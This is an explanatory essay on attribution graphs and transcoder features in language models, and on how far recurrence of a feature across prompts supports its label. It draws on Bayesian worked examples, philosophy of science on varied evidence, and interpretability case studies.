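# Recurring features across many attribution graphs as evidence for what the features mean

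## Attribution graphs, their features and how features get labels

An attribution graph maps how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. It links the words of the prompt to the predicted next word through internal units called features, and shows as a number how much each feature contributed to the ones after it. Researchers give the features they care about short labels, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and read the labelled graph as an account of the model's steps. They often treat recurrence, the appearance of the same feature in the graphs of several prompts, as support for its label. Whether recurrence is good support depends on what a feature is, how it gets into a graph, and where the label came from.

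### From neurons to features

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Attention layers and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers alternate in adding to that vector. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. MLP layers process each position separately, using many artificial neurons.

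It is hard to explain a model's output by looking at which neurons fired and what each one stands for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons as often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

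A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to separate concepts that are spread across many neurons. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations at one point in the model as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction, together with the rule for when it switches on, is a feature, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Training penalises having many features on at once, and the resulting features often have a recognisable theme.

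An SAE decomposes what is present at one point in the model, though, and leaves open how the next MLP layer computes with it. To trace the effect of a feature before an MLP on a feature after it, one has to go through a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer for one input need not hold for the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by changing the training target. Their transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output:

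$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the vector going into the MLP and $z(x)$ lists the activations of all the features, most of them zero. Each feature owns one row of $W_{enc}$, its encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and one column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder vector, which is the direction it writes into the residual stream. Training minimises

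$$\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

where the first term rewards imitating the MLP and the second rewards keeping few features active. What this buys is a very simple formula for the direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token: the earlier feature's activation, times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product stays fixed once training is over. And the features don't seem to get harder to read. In a blind comparison on a layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

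Ameisen and colleagues went one step further with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature takes its input at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, so the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is a sum over all features up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

with $a^{\ell'}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. The reason is that models often amplify the same piece of information layer after layer, and ordinary per-layer transcoders show this as a long chain of near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" a per-layer graph contained a path seven steps long made entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT graph folded them into features at layer 1. That is easier to read, at a price. In the per-layer graph the Copenhagen and Denmark features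 reinforced each other, and the CLT graph showed none of this. So a feature is a unit of a particular dictionary, and two dictionaries for the same model can carve up the same computation differently.

### Building the graph

Building an attribution graph starts with replacing every MLP layer with its transcoder reconstruction. On its own, the resulting "replacement model" only roughly matches the original. When Ameisen and colleagues used the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) they trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on half of their test prompts.

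To match the original model exactly on the one prompt under study, researchers take the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at each layer and token position, and add it back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

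Next they freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation layers at their values from the real run. The attention patterns determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation threshold, so everything between one feature and the next is linear. The graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended where it did, and this omission can lead to wrong labels.

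Linearity makes the edges easy to define. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

The factors, from left to right, are the source's activation, its decoder vector, a frozen Jacobian $J$ and the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian maps the source's output, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, to the place where the target takes its input. The formula includes a sum because a CLT feature writes at several layers; a per-layer transcoder needs only one term. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. A negative edge means the source lowered the target's input.

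A raw graph of even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the last step is pruning by influence, a node's total contribution to the output along all paths. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values of the edges and rescale the edges into each node to sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $N$. Its square holds the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of three-step paths, and the total is

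$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence is the average of its entries in $B$ for the candidate output tokens, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then does the same for edges at 98%. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

The thresholds were picked by hand. On one acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55. Completeness, roughly the share of the nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph, fell from 0.87 to 0.70. A feature can therefore be active on a prompt and still be missing from its graph. Influence also ignores sign, so a feature that strongly opposed the output ranks as high as one that strongly supported it.

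Outside Anthropic, most people build these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced. Its PyPI page gives the same 80% and 98% as defaults. The page also lists ready-made transcoders for several open models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B, which needs only modest hardware. This partly explains why that small 2024 model appears in so much of this literature.

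### The Dallas example

The standard introductory example is a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model might answer in two steps, as a person would, going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have just memorised the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features.

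After pruning, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with related meanings into supernodes, each of which has one label and counts as a single node. The simplified graph begins at the prompt tokens. A "Dallas" supernode feeds a "Texas" supernode, and a "capital" supernode feeds "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the "Texas" supernode is the evidence for an intermediate step. They also found "shortcut" reasoning running alongside the two-step path.

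The simplified diagram of an attribution graph shows only a small part of the graph's features. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, obtained a graph with 1,182 features after thresholding and a probability of 0.301 for "Austin". The human-annotated version on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and graphs, groups 21 features into five supernodes. They calculate that 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through those 21 features. Their own automatic method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, which carried 53% of the influence.

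A supernode's label also describes what its member features have in common on one prompt, and it may describe a given member poorly on other prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", they found three features that responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They grouped the three into one supernode because only the initial D mattered on that prompt. In a graph about Michael Jordan, they grouped in a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

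### Where labels come from

Most labels start with top-activating examples, the passages on which a feature activates most strongly. Researchers find these by running a large body of text through the model, then look for what the passages have in common. If the strongest activations are all on "Texas" and Texan place names, the obvious label is "Texas".

A feature's label can also come from its direct effect on the output. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores (logits) shows which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. This works best for features late in the model, where little computation remains before the output.

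Language models increasingly label features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini five passages that activate each feature, along with the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and asked for a short label. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, some labels fit the prompt well, such as "Texas (state)" and "say capital city". GPT-5 mini also gave the label "capital (economics)" to a feature whose top passages are about loans and capital markets. The feature is in the graph because the prompt contains the word "capital". The label summarizes the feature's examples fairly, but it would be odd to conclude from it that the model treated the prompt as being about finance.

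In an automatic test of such labels, a judge model that saw a feature's evidence picked the right description out of ten 80% of the time. But the descriptions were produced from the same kind of evidence, so a high score mostly means that the label summarises that evidence well. Patel and colleagues encountered this limitation on addition problems, where their supernodes scored 87% on a similar test with ten options, but only 12 of 1,885 supernode names referred to any arithmetic mechanism.

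Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract. To label these, Ameisen and colleagues also look at which features feed into each one in the graph and which it feeds into. This often helps, but the label then depends partly on an interpretation of the graph, so it can't independently confirm that interpretation.

### What a label claims

A feature's label can make an input-side claim about what activates the feature, such as "Texas", or an output-side claim about what the feature does to the model's output once it is active, such as "say Austin". A label can also make both claims. For example, Patel and colleagues describe a feature, "say 'governor'", that activates on the names of states and promotes the word "governor".

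A label's wording is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. Patel and colleagues' instructions to their labelling model allow a "say X" label for a feature that activates on small structural words just before X appears. Birardi and Paulo likewise assign their "Say" role based on where a feature's activation peaks and how late in the network it sits. These rules of thumb are sensible, but either can produce an output-side label from input-side evidence. Ameisen and colleagues report making this kind of mistake. Working from examples alone, they thought a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what came after it in the text.

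In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe what activates a unit separately from what it contributes to the output. They argue that top examples and promoted tokens both suffer from "locality bias" because both cover only the token where a unit fires. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to account for a neuron's firing only in the first three layers. So they trace each unit's activation back to all the prompt tokens and its contribution forward to the candidate outputs. They score each description by how well a second model can use it to predict the actual values.

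For a group labeled "state", the human description predicted the input side with a correlation of 0.93 and the output side with a correlation of 0.48. Across all eight groups in the capitals task, the human descriptions averaged 0.78 on the input side and 0.65 on the output side. These are groups of raw MLP neurons, so the numbers may not carry over to transcoder features, but the gap is what we would expect if people label mainly from activating text.

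### Ablation and steering

To test a claim about how a feature affects the output, one has to intervene on the feature and see how the output changes. Ablation removes the feature's contribution while the model runs, and steering adds the feature's direction or scales it up or down. Setting a feature to zero often changes little, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect their features capture only part of the mechanism.

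On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. This is good evidence for the two-step path, and replacing Texas with another state is an even stronger test. However, these experiments test whole supernodes, and a supernode can behave as labelled even if some of its features don't fit the label.

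Some successful interventions provide little evidence. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next matches the graph almost by construction. Effects further downstream are more informative, especially those on the model's output.

### One graph, one prompt

An attribution graph describes a single run of a model. In a review of circuit research by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors call these graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, for example, without showing how it adds numbers in general. They write that general structure often emerges only from studying many related prompts together.

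A single prompt can also leave a feature's label ambiguous. Birardi and Paulo discuss a feature at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that peaks weakly on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. From that prompt alone, it could be a detector for "is", something specific to this context, or a feature that promotes whatever word the model is about to produce. They then ran it on five other prompts built around the same concepts, where it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital". Its activation reached about 63 on one of these prompts, against 3.6 on the Dallas prompt. They labelled it "Say (capital)".

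## Why recurrence could support a label, and where the support stops

Birardi and Paulo settled on "Say (capital)" for their layer-20 feature after looking at five more prompts. Most appeals to recurrence rest on the same inference:

1. A correct label predicts on which other prompts the feature will appear and what it will do there.
2. The feature does appear on those prompts, and it does what the label predicts.
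3. If the label were wrong, this would be unlikely.
4. So the recurrence makes the label more probable than it was before.

The conclusion is only that the label becomes more probable, and it can still be probably wrong. Premise 1 requires a label that rules something out. "Related to government" fits so many prompts that finding the feature on one more of them adds little evidence. Premise 2 is a matter of measurement, and people use "recurs" for findings of quite different strength. Premise 3 is the main problem, because checking it requires a list of other things the feature could mean, and the graphs don't supply that list.

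### Active again, influential again, same role again

Suppose someone labels a feature "say a capital" from the Dallas graph, then runs the model on a prompt about the state containing Oakland. The weakest form of recurrence they could find is that the feature is active again. This bears on whether the label correctly describes the inputs that activate the feature, but not on whether the feature makes the model more likely to output a capital, which is what "say" means in the label.

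A feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations on natural prompts don't in general determine the effect of intervening on a feature. Two response functions can agree on every activation the prompts produce and still differ when an intervention pushes in a direction the prompts don't cover. In their example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by an activation-based score barely changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

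They chose this example after the fact, but their overall results point the same way. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they removed single features and looked at the cases where the output changed. A prediction from the model's gradients got the direction of the change right in 91–97% of them. A linear probe, fitted to activations at the final token, managed 17–35%. (Such a probe predicts no change at all for a feature that never fires at the final token.)

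A stronger finding is that the feature is influential again, meaning it survives pruning in the new graph. The edges of an attribution graph are closer to gradients than to correlations, so surviving is evidence about whether the model uses the feature on such prompts. It doesn't show what the model uses the feature for, because a feature that pushed towards the answer in one graph and away from it in the next would count as influential in both.

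The strongest finding that graphs alone can give is that a feature has the same role in several graphs. Similar things activate it, it feeds similar features, and it raises or lowers the kind of output that the label names. For example, "say a capital" would feed "say Sacramento" on the Oakland prompt as it fed "say Austin" on the Dallas prompt. This would be evidence about both what activates the feature and what the feature does, but only in the replacement model with its attention frozen. It wouldn't show what would happen if someone ablated or steered the feature in the original model.

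### A worked example and its ceiling

The following invented numbers illustrate how far repeated graphs can support a label. Suppose the label "say a capital" has a prior probability of 0.5, and a rival, "say a city", has 0.1. The rival fits every capital prompt equally well, since capitals are cities. The remaining 0.4 is the probability that the feature means something unrelated and only looks right by accident. The chance of seeing the expected role in a new graph is 0.9 if either the label or the rival is true, and 0.3 if the meaning is unrelated.

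| What the feature means | Prior | Chance of the role in one graph | After one graph | After three graphs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say a capital" (the label) | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| "Say a city" (the rival) | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Something unrelated | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |

By Bayes' rule, the label's probability after $n$ graphs that all show the role is

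$$P(\text{label}\mid n) = \frac{0.5 \cdot 0.9^n}{0.5 \cdot 0.9^n + 0.1 \cdot 0.9^n + 0.4 \cdot 0.3^n} = \frac{0.5}{0.6 + 0.4\,(1/3)^n}$$

More graphs raise the label's probability only by shrinking the last term in the denominator, which happens quickly. The label started out five times as probable as the rival, and that ratio stays the same however many state-capital graphs are added. The label's probability therefore never gets above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

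A prompt on which the label and its rival disagree gives far stronger evidence. For example, a prompt could ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The answer, Houston, is a city but not the capital, so the feature should be absent from the graph if the label is right and present if the rival is right. Suppose the probability that the feature is absent is 0.9 under the label and 0.1 under the rival. Finding it absent then raises the label's probability from 0.83 to 0.98, while finding it present lowers that probability from 0.83 to 0.36.

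The ceiling depends entirely on the prior for the best-fitting rival. A researcher who hasn't thought of a rival has in effect given it a prior of zero, so their calculation will wrongly approach 1.

### Rival labels that fit the same prompts

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training data all the doctors are men and there are no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish. The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no number of sentences like those in the training data can show which. The difference matters because only the "doctor" reading means that the model infers gender from profession.

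Competing labels like these also occur in real models. Several research groups had identified SAE features as "reasoning features" because they were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But reasoning text is also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a label that names only a cue word may fit the same passages. To test the two kinds of label against each other, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took passages without any reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the inserted tokens were enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the candidate features.

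For the features that resisted, the researchers had a language model write two kinds of counterexamples: text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but left the feature inactive. No feature met all their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The researchers describe these criteria as strict, and a feature that fails them might still track reasoning loosely.

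Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect shallow rivals. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a cue direction that all such texts share, and $g$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions. Training an SAE penalises activity in each direction separately. Because the second part is spread so thinly, most of it isn't worth the penalty, and the amount that survives shrinks exponentially in $(k-1)\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The cue survives much more easily. This is a simplified model, which they offer as motivation for the experiments. Still, it suggests that a prior of 0.1 for the shallow rival may be too kind to an abstract label. If label and rival start out equally probable, the ceiling in the worked example falls from 0.83 to 0.5.

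The rival explanation can also be a narrower label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature that an automatic labelling method had called "third-person singular verbs". Text written to fit that description failed to activate the feature, but the word "Hates" in film titles did activate it. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, every such title would have counted as a recurrence in favour of the wrong label.

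Labels sometimes draw finer distinctions than the features do. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports on five features with different coffee-related descriptions, one of them "references to cafes and coffee culture". The researchers chose words to fit each description, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for that one. They expected each feature to respond most strongly to its own list, but they could not tell the five apart this way. Testing only one of these features, on only its own list, would have seemed to confirm its description.

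One remedy is to consider competing explanations of a feature from the start. The labelling system in *SAGE* (2025) generates several, then tests and refines them against the feature's activations.

### When graphs share their errors

The figure of 0.81 after three graphs assumes that, given what the feature really means, knowing the result of one graph doesn't help predict the next. The chance that an unrelated meaning produces the role in all three graphs is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 only under that assumption.

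Graphs in one study usually share a dictionary and a pruning rule, and often a prompt template. Birardi and Paulo deliberately generate probe prompts that change the content words but keep the original's prepositions, answer position and approximate length. This is a sensible way to test whether a feature depends on a particular entity. But if a feature played its role in the original graph because of something about the template, rather than because of what its label describes, it will probably play the same role in the new graphs.

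Suppose an unrelated meaning that has produced the role once has a 0.8 chance, rather than 0.3, of producing it on each further prompt. The label's probability after three graphs is then 0.71 instead of 0.81. If the unrelated meaning is certain to produce the role again, the label's probability falls to 0.65, slightly below the 0.68 it had after one graph. It falls because a correct label would produce the role on only nine prompts in ten, while the shared error would produce it on every further prompt, so each further success slightly favours the error. The rival's ceiling still applies as well, since the rival fits the prompts without any error.

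### What philosophers of science found about varied evidence

Scientists often trust a result more when different methods agree on it. Wimsatt (1981) explains why in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. If each of $m$ methods has a probability $p_0$ of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that they all go wrong is $p_0^m$. He calls a result robust if it holds up across such methods.

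Wimsatt also warned about illusions of robustness, in which the methods only seem independent. His main example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups over others. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models by different biologists implied that it should rarely matter. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection was a strong force. When he re-examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. Some of the biologists were even sympathetic to group selection, but the variety of people and equations gave no protection against assumptions they shared. Varying the prompts likewise gives no protection against a flaw in the dictionary.

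Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that there are exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The natural advice to make the evidence as varied as possible rests on this thesis. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an instrument is fully reliable with probability $r$. Otherwise it is a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability $a$, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

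Take two positive reports on the same prediction of a hypothesis. One might expect reports from two independent instruments to be worth more than two from the same instrument. But the single instrument does better whenever

$$(1-r)(1-a) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

that is, when the instrument is probably unreliable and an unreliable one would rarely give a positive report. Two positives from it are then good evidence that it works, and this outweighs the benefit of independence.

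Their other result is closer to the case of attribution graphs, where one procedure checks a label's predictions on many prompts. When a single instrument tests different predictions of the same hypothesis, a second positive report can lower the probability of the hypothesis. This is most likely when the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable instrument would usually give positive reports, and the predictions often fail even if the hypothesis is true. The second positive report then mostly suggests that the instrument gives positive reports whether or not the predictions are true.

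Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as randomisers. An unreliable source may well be biased in the same direction each time, and this is also the more natural worry about a dictionary. If unreliable sources are modelled as biased in this way, fully independent sources do give stronger confirmation than a fully shared one. But when independence comes in degrees, more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation.

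Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the systematic bias and let one source test several predictions. They found exceptions even when the source is probably reliable. In one example, the source is reliable with probability 0.75, and the hypothesis starts at 0.5. Each prediction holds a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.79. A second, on a different prediction, lowers it to 0.67, because a biased source is easier to believe than two rare predictions both coming true. The probability that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report and to 0.67 after the second.

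In their model, the second report lowers the probability exactly when

$$r\,p\,q + \alpha(1-r)(p+q-1) < 0$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the chances that the prediction holds if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and $\alpha$ is the chance that an unreliable source is biased towards positive reports. This requires $p+q$ to be below 1. A label whose predictions nearly always come true when it is right is therefore safe from this particular problem. With the 0.9 and 0.3 of the worked example, the sum is 1.2. The labels to worry about are those whose features often fail to show up even when the label is right, perhaps because of heavy pruning, and where the person or model judging the graphs tends to find the expected role in any of them.

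Claveau and Grenier call the variety-of-evidence thesis an "exception-prone rule of thumb", which seems about right for features too. In their comparisons between extremes, replacing a shared source with fully independent ones always strengthened the support for a hypothesis, but testing a different prediction with the same source sometimes weakened it. So checking a label with a second dictionary, or by intervening on the feature, looks like a safer way to add variety than running the same procedure on more prompts.

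### Evidence that rules out a rival

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach thinks that independence is the wrong thing to look for. His example is Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles in a fluid. Robert Brown first saw it in the pollen of one plant and suspected that the grains' unusual shape caused it. He ruled that out when he saw the same motion in other pollens, and he ruled out a vital force in living matter when he saw it in powdered minerals. These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their equipment and most of the ways they could have gone wrong. Each new one counted because it could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

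On this account, a new result adds support when we would expect it under the favoured hypothesis but expect its absence under some surviving rival. The overall difference between the new test and earlier ones hardly matters. For attribution graphs, this means a prompt that changes one well-chosen term can add more support than a prompt on another subject. Although moving from American states to the capitals of Asia doesn't separate "say a capital" from "say a city", changing "capital" to "largest city" does.

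The account can only help us rule out rival hypotheses that somebody has thought of. According to *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* (2020), Paul Horwich's earlier eliminative account also supports the variety-of-evidence thesis, but only within a relatively narrow domain.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's reasoning for experiments like Brown's but argues that it is much harder to apply when the agreement is among models. If several epidemic models all show that an intervention works, its real-world success alone can't explain why they agree. The models must also be adequate for finding out whether it works. Attribution graphs are partly in the same position, because they describe a replacement model and the label is usually meant as a claim about the original. A correct label would explain the recurrence only if the dictionary were also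 good enough to reveal it, and more graphs from the same dictionary do little to test whether it is.

### The best case for recurrence

Recurrence is quick to check. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph by hand. Checking whether a known feature is active on a new prompt takes a single run of the model, and their own method typically needs only four or five probe prompts per graph. A researcher can check hundreds of features this way and save the more laborious interventions for the labels that pass.

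Checking new graphs can also refute a label, and a single failure can greatly weaken it. In the worked example, the label's probability would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.15 if the first new graph had lacked the expected role. The "third-person singular verbs" label failed this way, on text that anyone could have written. If a feature is inactive on a prompt where it must be active according to the label, that counts directly against the input-side claim, but a feature that is active and missing from the graph may only have fallen below the pruning threshold.

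Finally, a label made on one prompt can fail on the next. Patel and colleagues note that people often label a feature while looking at its prompt and its neighbours in the graph. Such a label will fit that prompt almost regardless of what the feature means, so the prompt can't count as one of the three graphs in the calculation. A new prompt can count if the researcher fixed the label beforehand and doesn't adjust it to suit the result. Failure is most likely when the new prompt looks nothing like the old one, as when Lindsey and colleagues followed an addition feature into text that contained no written sum.

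## Features traced in the same role in different prompts

Lindsey and colleagues traced an addition feature from the prompt "calc: 36+59=" into text without a written sum. In the graph for that prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches 95 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum's rough size and one that works out its last digit. The last-digit path runs through the addition feature, labelled "_6 + _9", which activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It feeds features for sums that end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call it a lookup-table feature because it works like one cell of a memorised addition table.

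### From a sum to a journal citation

There is little doubt about what activates such a feature within written sums. Lindsey and colleagues recorded feature activity on the equals sign for 10,000 prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They also found the same input, lookup and sum features in a graph for a chat in which the user asks "What is 36+59?"

They then read passages of ordinary text on which "_6 + _9" was active. They write that in these passages there is often a reason to expect a number ending in 5 that comes from adding 6 and 9. One passage is a table of astronomical measurements in which earlier observation periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The current period starts at minute 6, and the next number to predict is the minute it ends, 45.

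Another passage is a table of costs, where the entry after $26,880 is $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues explain this as an increase of $8,970, but that would give $35,850. The printed entries differ by $8,940. To get a 6 and a 9, one has to cut $26,880 down to 26 thousand but round the increase up to 9 thousand, which gives 26 + 9 = 35. The model may do something like that, since it has to produce the "35" first. But with so many numbers on the page, it is easy to find a suitable sum afterwards.

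The explanations of both tables are interpretations of the text that no intervention has tested. An intervention did test the explanation of the third passage, a list of academic references that ends with "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", in which 36 is the volume of the journal *Polymer* and 1995 is the year. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. For volume 36, this means adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

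Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the prediction of the year. It contained five features they recognised from the graphs of simple sums and two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0. Suppressing the lookup feature had a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through the sum features was strong enough to change the predicted year. When they replaced the lookup feature with the one for "_9 + _9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model now adds 9 and 9.

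So the feature plays a very similar role in the citation and in the sum, and the original model's output confirms this. But this is only one citation, and the researchers found it by looking at places where the feature was already active. They leave to future work the question of how the model determines that a citation calls for addition, and which numbers to add.

An addition feature can also respond to the same input in different prompts while its effect on the output changes. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model correctly completes with 27, the features for "4 + 5" promote the answer 9, as they would in a plain sum. They also feed a path that uses 9 as an intermediate step towards 27, with help from features that respond to the type of expression. The label "4 + 5" fits both prompts, while "say 9" would fit the plain sum equally well but leave out the features' contribution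 to 27.

### Features shared between languages

Translating a prompt changes nearly all of its words but not its task. Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and got three similar graphs. In each, features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, while separate features track the language and help select the right word in it.

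Of the 27 features in the multilingual supernodes, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. The lower count may understate how much of its processing the model shares across languages, because a dictionary can split one concept over several features, and different features then do the same job in different graphs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generalisation they find by matching features as a lower bound.

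They tested the shared structure with three swaps:

- **The operation.** They suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features from an English prompt that asks for a synonym of "small". In each language the model then gave a synonym, in that language.
- **The operand.** They replaced features for small size with features for heat from an English prompt about "hot". The model answered with an antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt.
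- **The language.** They replaced the early features that detect the language of the text with those for another language, and the answer changed language.

The first two swaps are strong evidence that these features' effects aren't tied to English, because features found on an English prompt had the expected effect in a Chinese one. However, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, and in all three languages the answer changed only at about four times that activation. For "small" and "hot", they also had many candidate features that seemed to respond to just the word, and used those with the highest influence in the graph.

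The swaps also provide evidence that the antonym features affect the features for "large". The graphs don't show this connection in any language, apparently because the antonym features act mainly by changing attention patterns.

To test whether languages share features beyond a few simple prompts, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either, and compared this fraction with the one for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. This comparison measures only whether features are active, not what roles they play.

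Perhaps models share features mainly because English dominates their training, and everything else gets translated into it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models to find out. They made small 12-layer and 4-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English set at 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, plus a 12-layer model without any English. For each feature $f$ they calculated

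$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the fraction of the passages activating the feature that are in language $l$. After rescaling, a score of 0 means that the feature is active in one language only, and 1 means that it is equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models the scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This happened with every mixture, including the one without English. The 4-layer models didn't show the pattern.

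Harrasse and colleagues traced graphs for a few sentences, including lists of weekdays or seasons and a prompt for the opposite of "men". Content words went through clusters shared across languages in the middle layers. Function words, as in the continuation of "It was a piece", mostly went through clusters specific to one language. The recurring unit is a cluster, which they assembled by hand from features whose automatic descriptions and top examples suggested similar functions. Finding a cluster of the same name in two graphs is weaker evidence about roles than finding the same feature in both, because the two clusters may contain different features.

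The prompt about "men" is the most informative of these, because some of the models get it wrong. The Arabic graph of the model trained on 90% English lacked a cluster called "Men&Women", which was present from the 50% mixture onwards. When Harrasse and colleagues added the cluster's direction to the residual stream, the model gave the correct answer.

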